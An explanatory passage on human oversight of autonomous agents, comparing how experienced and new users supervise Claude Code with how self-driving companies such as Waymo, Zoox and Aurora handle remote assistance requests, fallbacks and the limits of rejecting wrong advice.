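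People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in when something goes wrong. An agent that learned from new users' responses when to ask might therefore ask experienced users too often.

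Much less is public about how often self-driving vehicles ask for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, but their letters explain how they plan for slow, busy and tired helpers. Aurora (2026) designs its trucks to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Zoox monitors its staff's workload and may run fewer robotaxis if it gets too high. Waymo's staff can log out when they are tired, and the system then sends requests to someone else.

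According to Waymo's letter, its cars ask for advice in ambiguous situations even when they could confidently proceed. They remain in control while they wait, and the vast majority of questions are resolved before anyone answers. Asking early is a sensible way to deal with slow helpers, because the car can drop the question if it no longer needs an answer. It also means a raw count of requests would overstate how much help the cars use.

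Waymo has published enough data to calculate an upper limit on that help. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That averages at most about 106 seconds of staff time per ride. The true figure must be lower, since staff also spend time waiting for requests.

All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it clearly detects, such as a cyclist in its path, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer when it asked because it didn't understand the scene.
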